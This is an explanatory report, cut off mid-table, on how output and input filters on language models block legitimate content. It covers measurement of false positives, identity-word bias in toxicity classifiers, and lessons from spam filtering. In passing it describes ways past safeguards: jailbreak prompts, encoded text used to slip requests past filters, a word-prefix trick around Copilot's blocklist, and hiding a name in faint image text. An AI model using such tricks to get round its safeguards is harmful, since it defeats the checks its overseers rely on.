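# Collateral suppression: legitimate content blocked by output filters on language models, and how to measure it

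## What output filters do, and what counts as collateral suppression

Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually supplement the model's own safeguards with separate programs that check its inputs and outputs for harmful content. An output filter checks the text that the model generates, before or while the user sees it, and can stop it. An input filter checks the request, and anything else the model reads, before the model answers. Providers aim these filters at harms such as weapons instructions or working malware, but the filters occasionally catch a biology lesson or a routine security patch too. Collateral suppression is the legitimate content that these filters remove, cut off or divert to a weaker model.

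Several mechanisms can block an answer, and they leave different evidence, so it helps to follow a single exchange from start to finish.

### The path of one exchange

When a student asks a chatbot how a certain toxin acts on nerve cells, the model may also read stored memory, attached files and search results. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover all of this material, so content the student never typed can trigger a block.

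The input filter runs first. If it fires, the exchange ends and the model doesn't answer. If it doesn't fire, the model may still refuse without any filter being involved, because developers train models to turn down some requests. Otherwise the model writes a draft one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, and the output filter checks it. Many chat services stream their answers, showing the words as the model produces them, so the output filter has to check unfinished text and can fire in the middle of a sentence.

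If the output filter finds nothing, the student gets the answer. If it triggers before any text has been sent, the student sees a notice instead; if it triggers later, the answer breaks off. The provider may also set up a fallback, in which a less capable model answers the blocked request. Some services combine these responses. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a narrow set of higher-risk requests, some of which go to a fallback model while others are simply blocked.

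Fallback softens a block, but it can also affect later requests. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model after a switch until the user changes it back. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a similar rule for its programming interface, which developers use to build the models into their own products. If a developer has turned on the built-in fallback, later requests in the same conversation go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. One block can therefore downgrade several later answers that no filter flagged, and a count of blocks won't include them.

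Real systems do not always keep the stages this separate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, a version of the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users. For cybersecurity, Fable 5.1 has a cascade, in which a classifier that takes little compute screens all traffic and a second, which takes more, checks only what the first flags. The first is a probe, a small detector that works on the model's internal activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes text), and it flags whatever looks related to cybersecurity. The second is a separate language model trained as a classifier. The two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation. A block from such a system is hard to classify as purely an input block or purely an output block.

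### Scores, thresholds and the basic error measures

A classifier is a model trained to sort content into categories, typically by giving each text a score. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, cites a Google service that scores text by how likely it is to belong to categories such as violence or profanity. Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system acts. If the answer about the toxin scores 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, the filter blocks it at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7.

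Lowering a filter's threshold catches more harmful text but also more harmless text. Providers tend to accept that trade-off. OpenAI states in *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?*, a help page about its tool for trying out models, that it tunes moderation to minimise the chance of missing harmful content, and that some safe outputs get flagged as a result.

In an invented example, a service produces 10,000 answers. Its written policy prohibits 100 of them and allows the other 9,900.

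| | Filter blocks | Filter lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy prohibits | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Policy allows | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

A false positive is an item the filter blocks although the written policy allows it. There are 198 of them here. Four rates follow from the table:

- The false positive rate is the share of all allowed items that the filter blocks: 198 of 9,900, or 2%.
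- The flag rate is the share of all items, allowed or not, that the filter blocks: 288 of 10,000, or 2.9%.
- Precision is the share of blocked items that really are prohibited: 90 of 288, or 31%.
- Recall is the share of prohibited items that the filter blocks: 90 of 100, or 90%.

A filter that wrongly blocks only one allowed answer in fifty can still be wrong in more than two thirds of its blocks, because allowed answers are so much more common than prohibited ones. If only 10 of the 10,000 answers were prohibited, and recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, the filter would make 9 correct blocks and about 200 wrong ones, so precision would drop to roughly 4%. Users therefore learn little from a false positive rate unless they also know how much traffic it applies to, and precision measured on one service does not carry over to another.

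Lowering the filter's threshold blocks more prohibited answers but also more allowed ones. Suppose the provider lowers it, and the filter now blocks 98 of the 100 prohibited answers and 495 of the allowed ones. Recall rises from 90% to 98%, but the false positive rate rises from 2% to 5% and precision falls to 17%. The filter stops eight more harmful answers and blocks 297 more legitimate ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful the eight would have been, and for something like a working bioweapon protocol it might well be.

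Each of these measures also requires a judgment of which items the policy prohibits, and that judgment often comes from another classifier. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation right after responding. On Claude Fable 5, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, at a false positive rate of 1%. The 78% is recall measured against the stronger classifier's labels, so if that classifier wrongly flags a toxicology lecture and the self-assessment does too, the shared error raises the measured recall.

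### Three sources of collateral suppression

A filter can block legitimate content because the classifier misreads the policy, because the provider has set a safety margin, or because the policy itself prohibits some legitimate work. The user may see the same notice in all three cases.

When they hear of a false positive, most people picture a filter misreading harmless text. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, had filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not intend them to block general scientific discussion, yet its *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* advises users to avoid encoded text and even git commit hashes, the strings of letters and digits that identify versions of a program's code. Such strings resemble the disguised text people use to get forbidden requests past a filter. No weapons policy covers commit hashes, so a block of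 this kind is an error that better training data can in principle remove.

A safety margin is content that the provider judges very likely harmless but blocks on purpose, to be surer of catching what is harmful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on requests it knows are likely benign, and that it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin is partly a defense against jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around the safeguards. If the margin is wide, a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary reaches only content that was probably harmless anyway. This argument seems sensible, but it means blocking harmless requests to guard against harmful ones. A more accurate classifier would let the provider shrink the margin without reducing protection. Until the provider does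 so, the filter will keep blocking these harmless requests even when it works as intended.

Filters also block legitimate work because the policy itself covers it. This happens mostly with dual-use knowledge, which serves both beneficial and harmful ends. For Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity work into four categories: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. The high-risk category includes penetration testing, in which a client hires specialists to break into its own systems and find the weak points. Anthropic acknowledges that this is part of the daily work of security professionals, but blocks it until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. Hired testers have authorisation, but the text of a conversation can rarely prove it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives a similar example from biology, where makers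 of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. A classifier that applied such a policy without error would still block them. Avoiding this would require a different policy or a way to verify who is asking.

In practice, these cases can be hard to tell apart. Anthropic expects to allow many requests in its low-risk category, such as tests of encryption protocols for research, but it still blocks a large fraction of them as part of the margin. An outsider who sees one such test blocked cannot tell whether the classifier made an error or worked as intended. The provider can judge better because it knows what it intended the classifier to block, but a borderline request may still fit more than one description.

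### What a published figure counts

These distinctions matter because providers don't always count the same thing as a false positive. Even Anthropic, which has published more on this than most, has used the term inconsistently. Its June 2026 post on redeploying Fable 5 counts blocks inside the safety margin as false positives. Its August post on biology first applies the term to classifiers that fire on content outside their intended scope, then, a few paragraphs later, to low-risk requests inside the margin. The September system card defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", and states separately that a wider safety margin will continue to block some benign or borderline uses.

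Under the September wording, a deliberate block of harmless work does not count as a false positive. In an example from the same system card, Fable 5.1 lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but blocks the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form, because attackers more commonly work that way. Anthropic concedes that some people have innocent reasons to search a binary, but their blocked requests are not counted as false positives.

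The invented table shows how much this matters. Suppose that of the 198 allowed answers the filter blocked, 60 were misreadings and 138 sat in the safety margin. The false positive rate is 0.6% if it includes only the blocks the provider did not intend, and 2% if it includes every blocked answer that the written policy allows. Now suppose also that 50 of the 90 blocked "prohibited" answers were meant for hired testers doing their jobs. Neither rate includes these, but they bring the legitimate content lost to 248 of the 288 blocked answers. The second definition of "false positive", which includes the safety margin, is more useful because a provider's intention to block something harmless does not make it prohibited. Collateral suppression is broader and also includes the testers' blocked answers.

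Other published figures do not measure false positives. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered on average in less than 5% of sessions. This is a flag rate per session, so a long session with a single block counts the same as a short one in which everything was blocked. It is also an average over all topics, so it could be low even though, as Anthropic later wrote, the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch.

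The latest such figure, from November 2026, is for Fable 5.2. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing than with Fable 5.1. This is very probably good news for legitimate users, but the size of the gain is unclear because a count of blocks doesn't separate wrongful blocks from correct ones. The same drop would reduce the 288 blocks in the table to about 130. If the filter still caught its 90 prohibited answers, wrongful blocks would fall from 198 to 40. If it caught only 45, they would fall to 85. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which favours the first scenario.

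The September system card contains one measurement that comes closer. Anthropic took a sample of cybersecurity traffic from two older models, had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, and checked how many of these each set of safeguards would block. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, though more than Claude Opus 5's. Because the policy allows purely defensive work, the result approximates a false positive rate for that work, to the extent that the language model sorted the sessions correctly. It doesn't cover the dual-use work that the sorting left out.

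### What each kind of block leaves behind

Which stage fired matters a great deal when checking whether a block was justified, because an output filter leaves a suppressed draft. A reviewer can sample these drafts, compare each with the policy, and judge the text the user would have received. In the student's case, the draft might be a textbook paragraph on nerve signalling or directions for extracting the toxin, and a reviewer could not tell which from the question alone.

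When a filter blocks the input, the reviewer has only the request, and must either guess what the model would have written or run the request again with the filter off. A rerun helps, but a model's answers vary between runs, so it shows only what the model might have written, and there is no suppressed text to compare it with. When the model itself refuses, the reviewer has the request and the refusal, but not the missing answer. When a filter cuts off an answer midway, the reviewer has only the part of the draft produced before the filter fired.

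Reviewers also have to sample suppressed drafts before the provider deletes them. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, a consulting firm's article, describes a 30-day retention window for these models, and one stated purpose of the window is to reduce false positives.

Outside observers often cannot tell which stage blocked a request. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for developers, stresses that a classifier block is distinct from a refusal by the model, but both arrive under the same label, "refusal". A second field can name the policy area, such as cybersecurity or biology, which suggests that a classifier was responsible, but this field can be empty and does not identify the stage. If the record for the blocked attempt shows output tokens, the model had begun a draft. If it shows none, the block probably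 came at the input or before the output filter had released anything.

Developers can look up these records for their own requests. Ordinary users see an error message or a notice that the model has switched, and that is usually all the evidence they have when they complain publicly that a harmless question was blocked. Neither the provider's launch figure for Fable 5 nor the 55% reported for Fable 5.2 separates input blocks from output blocks, so these figures don't show how many blocked exchanges left a draft that someone could examine.

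## Why filters react to words instead of meaning

When a filter wrongly blocks harmless text, the cause is often a single word that also appears in harmful text. The simplest filters check text against a list of such words. More elaborate ones learn from examples how strongly each word predicts harm, and the newest use language models that can process a whole conversation. The newer methods avoid some of the cruder mistakes, but they still rely too much on words and topics.

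### Word lists

The most basic filter searches for a string of letters and blocks any text that contains it. In April 1996, such a filter at the internet provider AOL prevented people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts, because the second to fifth letters of the town's name spell an obscene word. The error has been known as the Scunthorpe problem ever since. The filter matched a substring within a longer word because it did not check where the word began and ended.

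Matching only whole words avoids the Scunthorpe problem, but a whole word can also have a harmless meaning. In January 2021 Facebook apologised for muting and banning users after it mistook Plymouth Hoe, a landmark in Devon, for a misogynistic insult. Operators can add exceptions, but only after somebody notices the error. The New Zealand town of Whakatāne did this when the filter on its free wireless service blocked the town's name.

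Developers later used similar lists with language models. In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found that GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as programmers type, came with a coded list of 1,170 words. According to NYU's *Banned*, the list filtered both what the programmer typed and what Copilot generated. Besides offensive terms, it included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Dolan-Gavitt called it "really just a list of bad words" and thought some entries were there to spare the company embarrassment.

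The list disrupted ordinary programming work. In *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a GitHub discussion thread, users complained that Copilot stopped making suggestions in code that contained "gender" or "sex". One of them worked in the fashion industry, where software has to record customers' age and gender. Another suggested getting around the block by putting "x_" in front of a blocked word. This would presumably work just as well for someone determined to get offensive output, so a list like this can inconvenience honest users without doing much to prevent misuse.

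ChatGPT provided a more public example in late 2024, when users asked it "Who is David Mayer?" The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) describes how the chatbot stopped partway through its answer, deleted the text it had already shown and displayed an error message. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five other names with the same effect, including those of the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. The names worked normally in OpenAI's API. This suggests that a separate filter on ChatGPT's output blocked them, since a refusal by the model itself would probably have appeared in both places.

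Ars Technica traces the filter to Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery. In April 2023, OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* called this account of the motive mostly speculation. The Ars Technica reporter, Benj Edwards, replied in the comments that OpenAI had never disputed it. The explanation seems likely for Hood, but OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged David Mayer's name by mistake.

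If that is right, the block on Hood's name stopped true statements about Hood in order to catch false ones, while the block on Mayer's name was simply an error. Both blocks also affected everyone else with those names. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a student called David Mayer. It also reports that Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, found a way to exploit the filter by hiding the name in faint letters inside an image. ChatGPT stopped when it read the image, and a user might not have known why.

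### One word's weight in a statistical filter

Statistical filters give each word a weight instead of allowing or banning it. The simplest common version is naive Bayes, long used in spam filtering. It compares how often each word appears in harmful and harmless examples, converts the ratio into a weight, and adds up the weights of the words in a message. It is "naive" because it treats every word as independent of the others.

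Word frequencies in real comments show how this goes wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) uses comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Human raters labelled a comment toxic if it was rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion, and non-toxic otherwise. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In a test set from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic.

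Out of 10,000 such comments, 960 would be toxic, and about 29 of those would contain "gay". About 50 comments in total would contain the word, so about 21 of them would be harmless. Someone who knew only that a comment contained "gay" would put the probability that it was toxic at 29 in 50, or 58%.

Naive Bayes does the same calculation in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that a comment is toxic divided by the probability that it isn't. Log-odds of zero mean a 50% probability. The log-odds start at ln(960/9,040), or −2.24, before the filter processes any words. The word "gay" is about 12.8 times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones, so its weight is ln(12.8), or +2.55. The word "homosexual", which Dixon and colleagues found in 0.8% of toxic comments and 0.2% of all comments, has a weight of +1.77 by the same method. For simplicity, assume the other words below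 are equally common in toxic and harmless comments and so have a weight of zero.

| Message | Log-odds | Estimated probability of being toxic |
|---|---|---|
| "I am a tall man" | −2.24 | 9.6% |
| "I am a gay man" | −2.24 + 2.55 = 0.31 | 58% |
| "Gay means homosexual" | −2.24 + 2.55 + 1.77 = 2.08 | 89% |

At a threshold of 50%, one word alone makes the filter block the second message and not the first. The third message, a dictionary definition, has the highest score. The two identity words tend to appear in the same discussions, so the second word adds little information, but naive Bayes counts it in full. The more directly a text discusses the subject, the higher it scores.

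The 58% is accurate for those Wikipedia comments, but if no other word lowers the score, a filter that acts on it blocks all 50 comments that contain "gay", including the 21 harmless ones. The false positive rate for harmless comments with the word is then 100%. Those 21 errors add only about 0.2 percentage points to the rate for all harmless comments, so a provider that looked only at the overall rate would hardly notice them. The filter would also apply the weight it learned from Wikipedia to a forum where gay people talk to each other, even though a much smaller share of the comments with the word would presumably be toxic there.

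### How trained classifiers pick up the same habit

A neural network can take word order and combinations into account, so it could in principle learn that "I am a gay man" is harmless and "I hate all gay people" isn't. Dixon and colleagues trained one on 127,820 Wikipedia comments, and early versions still gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. Most current thinking on the problem comes from their explanation and a later one about annotators.

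One explanation is that the training data contained too few harmless comments with the word "gay". A network that treats the word as a sign of abuse makes few mistakes on such data, so training doesn't push it to use the rest of the sentence, even if it is able to.

Dixon and colleagues also tested this explanation. They listed 51 identity terms, found the ones that toxic comments used disproportionately, and added 4,620 harmless Wikipedia passages containing those terms to the training data. They trained a control version with 4,620 randomly chosen Wikipedia passages instead. They then tested all versions on 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, built from templates such as "I am a [identity]". For each version, they summed the absolute differences between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate.

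The targeted passages cut this total from 74.1 to 52.9, while the random ones left it slightly higher, at 77.7. General accuracy hardly changed. This is good evidence that the lopsided data caused a substantial part of the bias, because the same amount of other text did not reduce it. But a large gap remained, and the fix required knowing which words to rebalance.

The labels that rebalancing relies on may be wrong, as Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. They studied two collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, which crowdworkers had labelled for offensive or abusive language. From each tweet's vocabulary, they estimated how likely it was to be in African American English, a dialect common among but not unique to African Americans. Tweets more likely to be in that dialect were more often labelled offensive in the first collection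 (a correlation of 0.42) and abusive in the second (0.35).

Classifiers trained on these labels reproduced the pattern. In the first collection, the classifier wrongly marked 46.3% of non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, against 9.0% of those in what the researchers call White-aligned English. The true gap is probably wider, because these rates are measured against the annotators' labels and so exclude any error the classifier shares with the annotators.

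In an example from the same paper, Perspective, a widely used toxicity-scoring tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. Speakers of the dialect understand both sentences to mean the same harmless thing.

To see whether annotators' assumptions were responsible, Sap and colleagues had new groups of workers rate 1,351 tweets. Some saw only the tweet, some also saw its estimated dialect, and some were also told to consider the author's likely race. Workers rated whether each tweet could offend anyone, and on a scale from 0 to 1, the average for tweets in African American English fell from 0.55 to 0.44 with either addition. Ratings of whether the tweet offended the worker personally fell significantly only when workers were told to consider race, from 0.33 to 0.25. Three quarters of the workers described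 themselves as white, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the experiment can't establish which ratings were right. It does show that the label depends partly on what the annotator knows about the speaker, which is information the classifier doesn't have.

Collecting more tweets wouldn't fix this if the same kind of annotators labelled them, since the new labels would contain the same error. Dixon and colleagues largely avoided the problem by taking their extra passages from published encyclopedia articles. A check of 1,000 of these passages found that 99.5% were harmless.

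### What a minimal pair can and cannot prove

The most direct way to find out whether a word affects a filter is to change only that word. Two texts that differ in only one word or phrase are called a minimal pair. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of toxicity classifiers that rated "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as nontoxic.

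A person's name can change a toxicity score, just as a word for a group can. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) reports toxicity scores for "I hate" followed by a singer's name. The score was 0.69 for Rihanna, 0.74 for Taylor Swift, 0.80 for Katy Perry and 0.90 for Justin Timberlake. A filter with a threshold of 0.75 would block the sentences about Perry and Timberlake and allow the other two.

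If a filter always gives the same result for the same text, a minimal pair proves that the word caused the change in decision in that sentence. An outsider can run this test without access to the filter's code or to any user data. The test doesn't show which of the two decisions was wrong. A strict policy might prohibit all four sentences about singers, in which case the error is letting two of them through. The test also doesn't show how often the problem arises in real use, because testers choose their own sentences.

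The method also works only if the swap leaves the rest of the meaning unchanged. Replacing "gay" with "straight" in a sentence about hate crimes changes what the sentence claims, so a filter might reasonably score the two versions differently. With a chatbot, changing a word in the question also changes the answer, so the tester can't tell whether the filter reacted to the word or to other differences in the answer. To isolate an output filter, the tester has to submit finished text to it directly. Commercial moderation services allow this, but filters built into chatbots usually don't.

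### Five commercial services

The largest recent test of this kind, *Lost in Moderation* (2025), covers five services that companies can buy or use for free to screen text. Between March and August 2024, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. They report that OpenAI's service was also ChatGPT's hate speech filter.

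The texts came from four research datasets. Civil Comments contains fairly long comments from news sites, while HateXplain contains short, explicit posts. SBIC focuses on stereotypes and implied insults, and ToxiGen includes machine-written text that is hateful without using slurs. The table gives each service's false positive rate.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
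| Amazon | 7.5% | 44.2% | 12.9% | 7.2% |
| Google | 58.4% | 76.8% | 50.3% | 39.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 61.2% | 32.0% | 16.4% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 5.6% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 42.3% | 21.8% | 1.2% |

Rates on an ordinary website would differ from these, because half the texts in each dataset are hateful and the harmless half contains many borderline cases. A low rate can also be misleading. Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ToxiGen texts, but it missed 75.4% of the hateful ones.

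To find out which words caused the errors, Hartmann and colleagues applied SHAP to texts the services had misclassified. This method masks words in different combinations to measure how much each contributes to the score. Identity words such as "gay" and "muslim" were among the main contributors to OpenAI's false positives on ToxiGen. For Google, 26 of the 50 strongest contributors were identity words.

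Two of the researchers then read 928 of the false positives and sorted them by type. Neutral sentences containing an identity word ranged from 6% of Perspective's errors to 27% of Microsoft's. Perspective's low share may reflect Jigsaw's earlier work on this problem. Counter-speech, or replies that challenge hateful statements and often repeat their language, made up 6% to 9% of each service's errors. Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group now use among themselves, made up 10% of OpenAI's errors and 6% of Amazon's, but none of Google's or Perspective's. These are shares of very different totals, so they can't show which service suppresses the most counter-speech.

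The researchers judged 13% of Perspective's false positives and 10% of OpenAI's to be hateful after all, and were unsure about another 9% to 17% for each service. The rates in the table are therefore probably somewhat too high, but this much mislabeling would not explain Google's results.

Relying on words also lets hateful text through. All five services did badly at detecting implied hate that used no obvious terms, and words such as "lucky" and "health" helped make hateful sentences look harmless. Changing the threshold can't fix both errors, because a threshold that catches more hate also wrongly blocks more sentences about gay or Muslim people.

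Hartmann and colleagues also ran a minimal-pair test, swapping identity words for the corresponding majority terms in about 35,000 sentence pairs. They used 34 pairs of terms that they considered neutral. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the hate score on every service. The average difference was 0.24 for "gay" and 0.05 for the broader label. For Latino people, the minority term mostly scored lower than "white". OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

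Google's results suggest that a filter can pass a minimal-pair test on the obvious word and still block a lot of harmless text on the subject. On ToxiGen, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people. Only 200 were toxic, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Its error rates for texts about Muslims led the researchers to expect a large effect from swapping Muslim identity words too, but they didn't find one. They suspect that related words such as "Islam", or indirect references to the group, caused the errors.

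### Topics as cues in language-model moderators

Language models have replaced older classifiers in many moderation systems, and they understand sentences much better. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether these models still react to words instead of meaning in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*. They gave several models comments that human annotators had judged harmless and asked whether each was toxic.

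In a sample of 30,000 harmless comments from Civil Comments, OpenAI's GPT-4o flagged 49% of those that contained an offensive term and 5.6% of those that didn't. But comments without offensive terms were so much more common that they accounted for 70% of its errors. Across all three datasets in the study, they accounted for about 42%. A provider that corrected only for swear words and slurs would leave these errors in place.

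Wang and colleagues suspected that the models were associating some topics with toxicity. For short comments without offensive terms, they asked the same model to imagine who would write each comment and in what situation. They then measured whether the imagined scenario was closer in meaning to a topic, such as politics, than the comment was. Each topic's score was the share of scenarios that had moved towards it minus the share that had moved away. They compared the scores for wrongly flagged comments with those for correctly passed comments.

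Debate, conspiracy and politics stood out among the wrongly flagged comments, while racial topics showed little difference. GPT-4 Turbo tilted more towards those first three topics than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, even though it made fewer errors. This part of the study is only suggestive because, as the researchers stress, an imagined scenario isn't a record of why the model flagged a comment.

In a second, more direct experiment, the researchers put a short introduction in front of 5,000 harmless comments and changed only the topic and speaker. The neutral version was "In a discussion about something, someone commented". The table shows the share of comments that each model wrongly flagged.

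| Introduction | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.60% | 0.98% | 5.56% |
| Workplace, a colleague | 0.74% | 1.34% | 5.02% |
| Politics, a politician | 0.86% | 1.88% | 6.16% |
| Politics, a Democrat | 0.60% | 1.36% | 5.74% |
| Politics, a Republican | 0.76% | 2.14% | 6.62% |

The comments were identical in every row, so the introduction caused the differences. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, attributing a comment to a Republican more than doubled the false positive rate. The shifts were small, at most 1.2 percentage points, and the choice of model mattered far more than the topic. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of topic from that of speaker, because the political introduction also changed "someone" to "a politician". Still, a model can treat the same harmless words differently depending on who supposedly said them and where.

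### Whether reading the whole exchange solves the problem

A filter that processes the whole conversation can detect that a slur appears in a quotation, or that the user asked about the history of the word. Hartmann and colleagues cite earlier research in which information about the sender or the situation improved moderation. In the comparison of eleven language models by Wang and colleagues, larger models also tended to produce fewer false positives than smaller ones from the same group. More capable filters with more context should therefore make fewer errors.

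Filters that read whole conversations may still react to words instead of meaning. The network that Dixon and colleagues trained could use the context within a comment, but it relied on identity words because nothing in its training data counteracted this. A filter trained on conversations could do the same if nearly all its examples about some topic were harmful. Extra context can also introduce new cues. In the experiment with introductions, one added sentence raised the error rate, and the checks on Claude Fable 5 cover stored memory and attached files, so there are many more places where a suspicious word could appear. Anthropic's advice to avoid commit hashes with Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that surface features can still trigger fairly recent classifiers.

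Some of the relevant context isn't in the exchange. Whether a slur is an insult or a greeting can depend on who is speaking to whom. The annotators in the experiment by Sap and colleagues changed their ratings when they learned something about the speaker that the tweet didn't state. A filter could try to infer the speaker's identity from the conversation, but that would mean making assumptions about people based on how they write.

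None of these studies ran a filter on a full chatbot conversation, and the models they tested are now several generations old. A proper test would run the same drafts through the same filter with and without the rest of the conversation, swap the identity or topic words in each version, and measure how much the added context reduces the difference the swaps make. Until someone publishes such a test, it is most reasonable to expect that reading the whole conversation reduces these errors by an unknown amount but does not eliminate them.

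## What spam filters and web filters blocked by mistake

Spam filters and web filters had the problem of collateral suppression long before language models did. Email researchers had to decide how much spam a filter must catch to justify losing one legitimate message. In the United States, a court case over online pornography depended partly on how well web filters worked, so statisticians estimated how many ordinary pages they blocked. Both fields produced methods that suit output filters, and some figures that are easy to misread.

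### What a lost email costs

A person can delete an unwanted advertisement in a second but may never learn about a job offer that a filter threw away. *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* (Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues, 2000) built this difference into the filter by treating a blocked legitimate message as λ times as serious an error as a spam message let through, with λ chosen according to what happens to blocked mail. *Stacking classifiers for anti-spam filtering of e-mail* (Sakkis and colleagues, 2001) set out three cases.

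| What happens to a blocked message | Weight λ | Block if the probability of spam exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| The filter deletes it | 999 | 99.9% |
| The sender has to send it again | 9 | 90% |
| The user still gets it, marked as possible spam | 1 | 50% |

The thresholds follow from the weights. To minimize the expected weighted error, a filter should block a message only when it is more than λ times as likely to be spam as legitimate mail, which means a probability of spam above λ/(1+λ).

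The researchers also used the weights to judge whether a filter was worth having. Their total cost ratio divides the number of spam messages by the sum of the number the filter missed and λ times the number of legitimate messages it blocked. A ratio below 1 means users would be better off without the filter.

One test in *An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering* used 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. With λ at 9, a naive Bayes filter missed 104 spam messages and blocked 2 legitimate ones, so the ratio was 481/(104 + 9 × 2), or 3.9. With λ at 999, it missed 168 and blocked no legitimate mail, for a ratio of 2.9. But blocking just one legitimate message would have added 999 to the denominator and cut the ratio to 0.4. This probably explains why the paper concluded that the filter wasn't viable if it deleted what it blocked, despite its high precision and recall.

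The exact weights are hard to defend. Cormack and Lynam, in *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, quote Hidalgo's objection that nobody had evidence that a wrongful block was 9 or 999 times worse than a missed spam message. The actual harm varies a lot between users and messages. The order of the three cases is much more convincing than the numbers, because a mistake matters less when people can easily undo it.

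### Reporting the two errors separately

If nobody knows how to weight the two errors, a tester can report them separately and let readers apply their own weights. The Spam Track, a public test of spam filters that Cormack and Lynam coordinated, did this from 2005. It was part of TREC, a series of evaluations run by the US standards agency NIST. According to Virus Bulletin's *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2006), the main measures were the percentage of legitimate mail ("ham") that a filter misclassified, which is its false positive rate, and the percentage of spam it misclassified.

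*TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview*, by Cormack and Lynam, describes tests of spam filters on eight collections of real email. Each filter received the messages in the order they had arrived. After every decision, the testers gave the filter the correct label, so that it could learn as it would from an attentive user. The filters also gave each message a score, so the testers could calculate the results at other thresholds.

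NIST reported how much spam each filter let through at different rates of lost legitimate mail. The SpamProbe filter let through 0.65% of spam when it lost 1% of legitimate mail, 2.8% when it lost 0.1%, and 15.3% when it lost 0.01%. The last estimate is very rough, with a confidence interval from 2% to 59%, because it depends on so few legitimate messages.

A single accuracy figure would hide this trade-off. Cormack and Lynam ran variants of six open-source filters on all 49,086 messages that one person received between August 2003 and March 2004. A version of SpamAssassin that learned from corrections lost 6 of the 9,038 legitimate messages and let through 605 of the 40,048 spam messages. With the threshold that gave the best accuracy, it would have made about 340 errors instead of 611, but it would have lost about 146 legitimate messages instead of 6. Accuracy improved because spam made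 up 82% of the mail, so a small increase in the share of spam caught outweighed a larger increase in the share of legitimate messages lost.

The results also depend on who decides what counts as legitimate. Cormack and Lynam started with the recipient's own corrections, then asked the recipient to recheck every message on which a filter and the current label disagreed. They repeated this until the labels stopped changing. Virus Bulletin warns that a lack of complaints doesn't show that the filter was right, since users may not notice a missing message. It also warns that removing hard-to-classify messages tends to make filters look better than they are.

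### Which legitimate messages went missing

Cormack and Lynam also sorted the lost messages by genre. They classified a random sample of 352 legitimate messages to find out how common each genre was overall. The table combines the four set-ups that lost the fewest messages and compares them with CRM114, the filter that lost the most.

| Genre | Share of legitimate mail | Lost by the best four set-ups | Lost by CRM114 |
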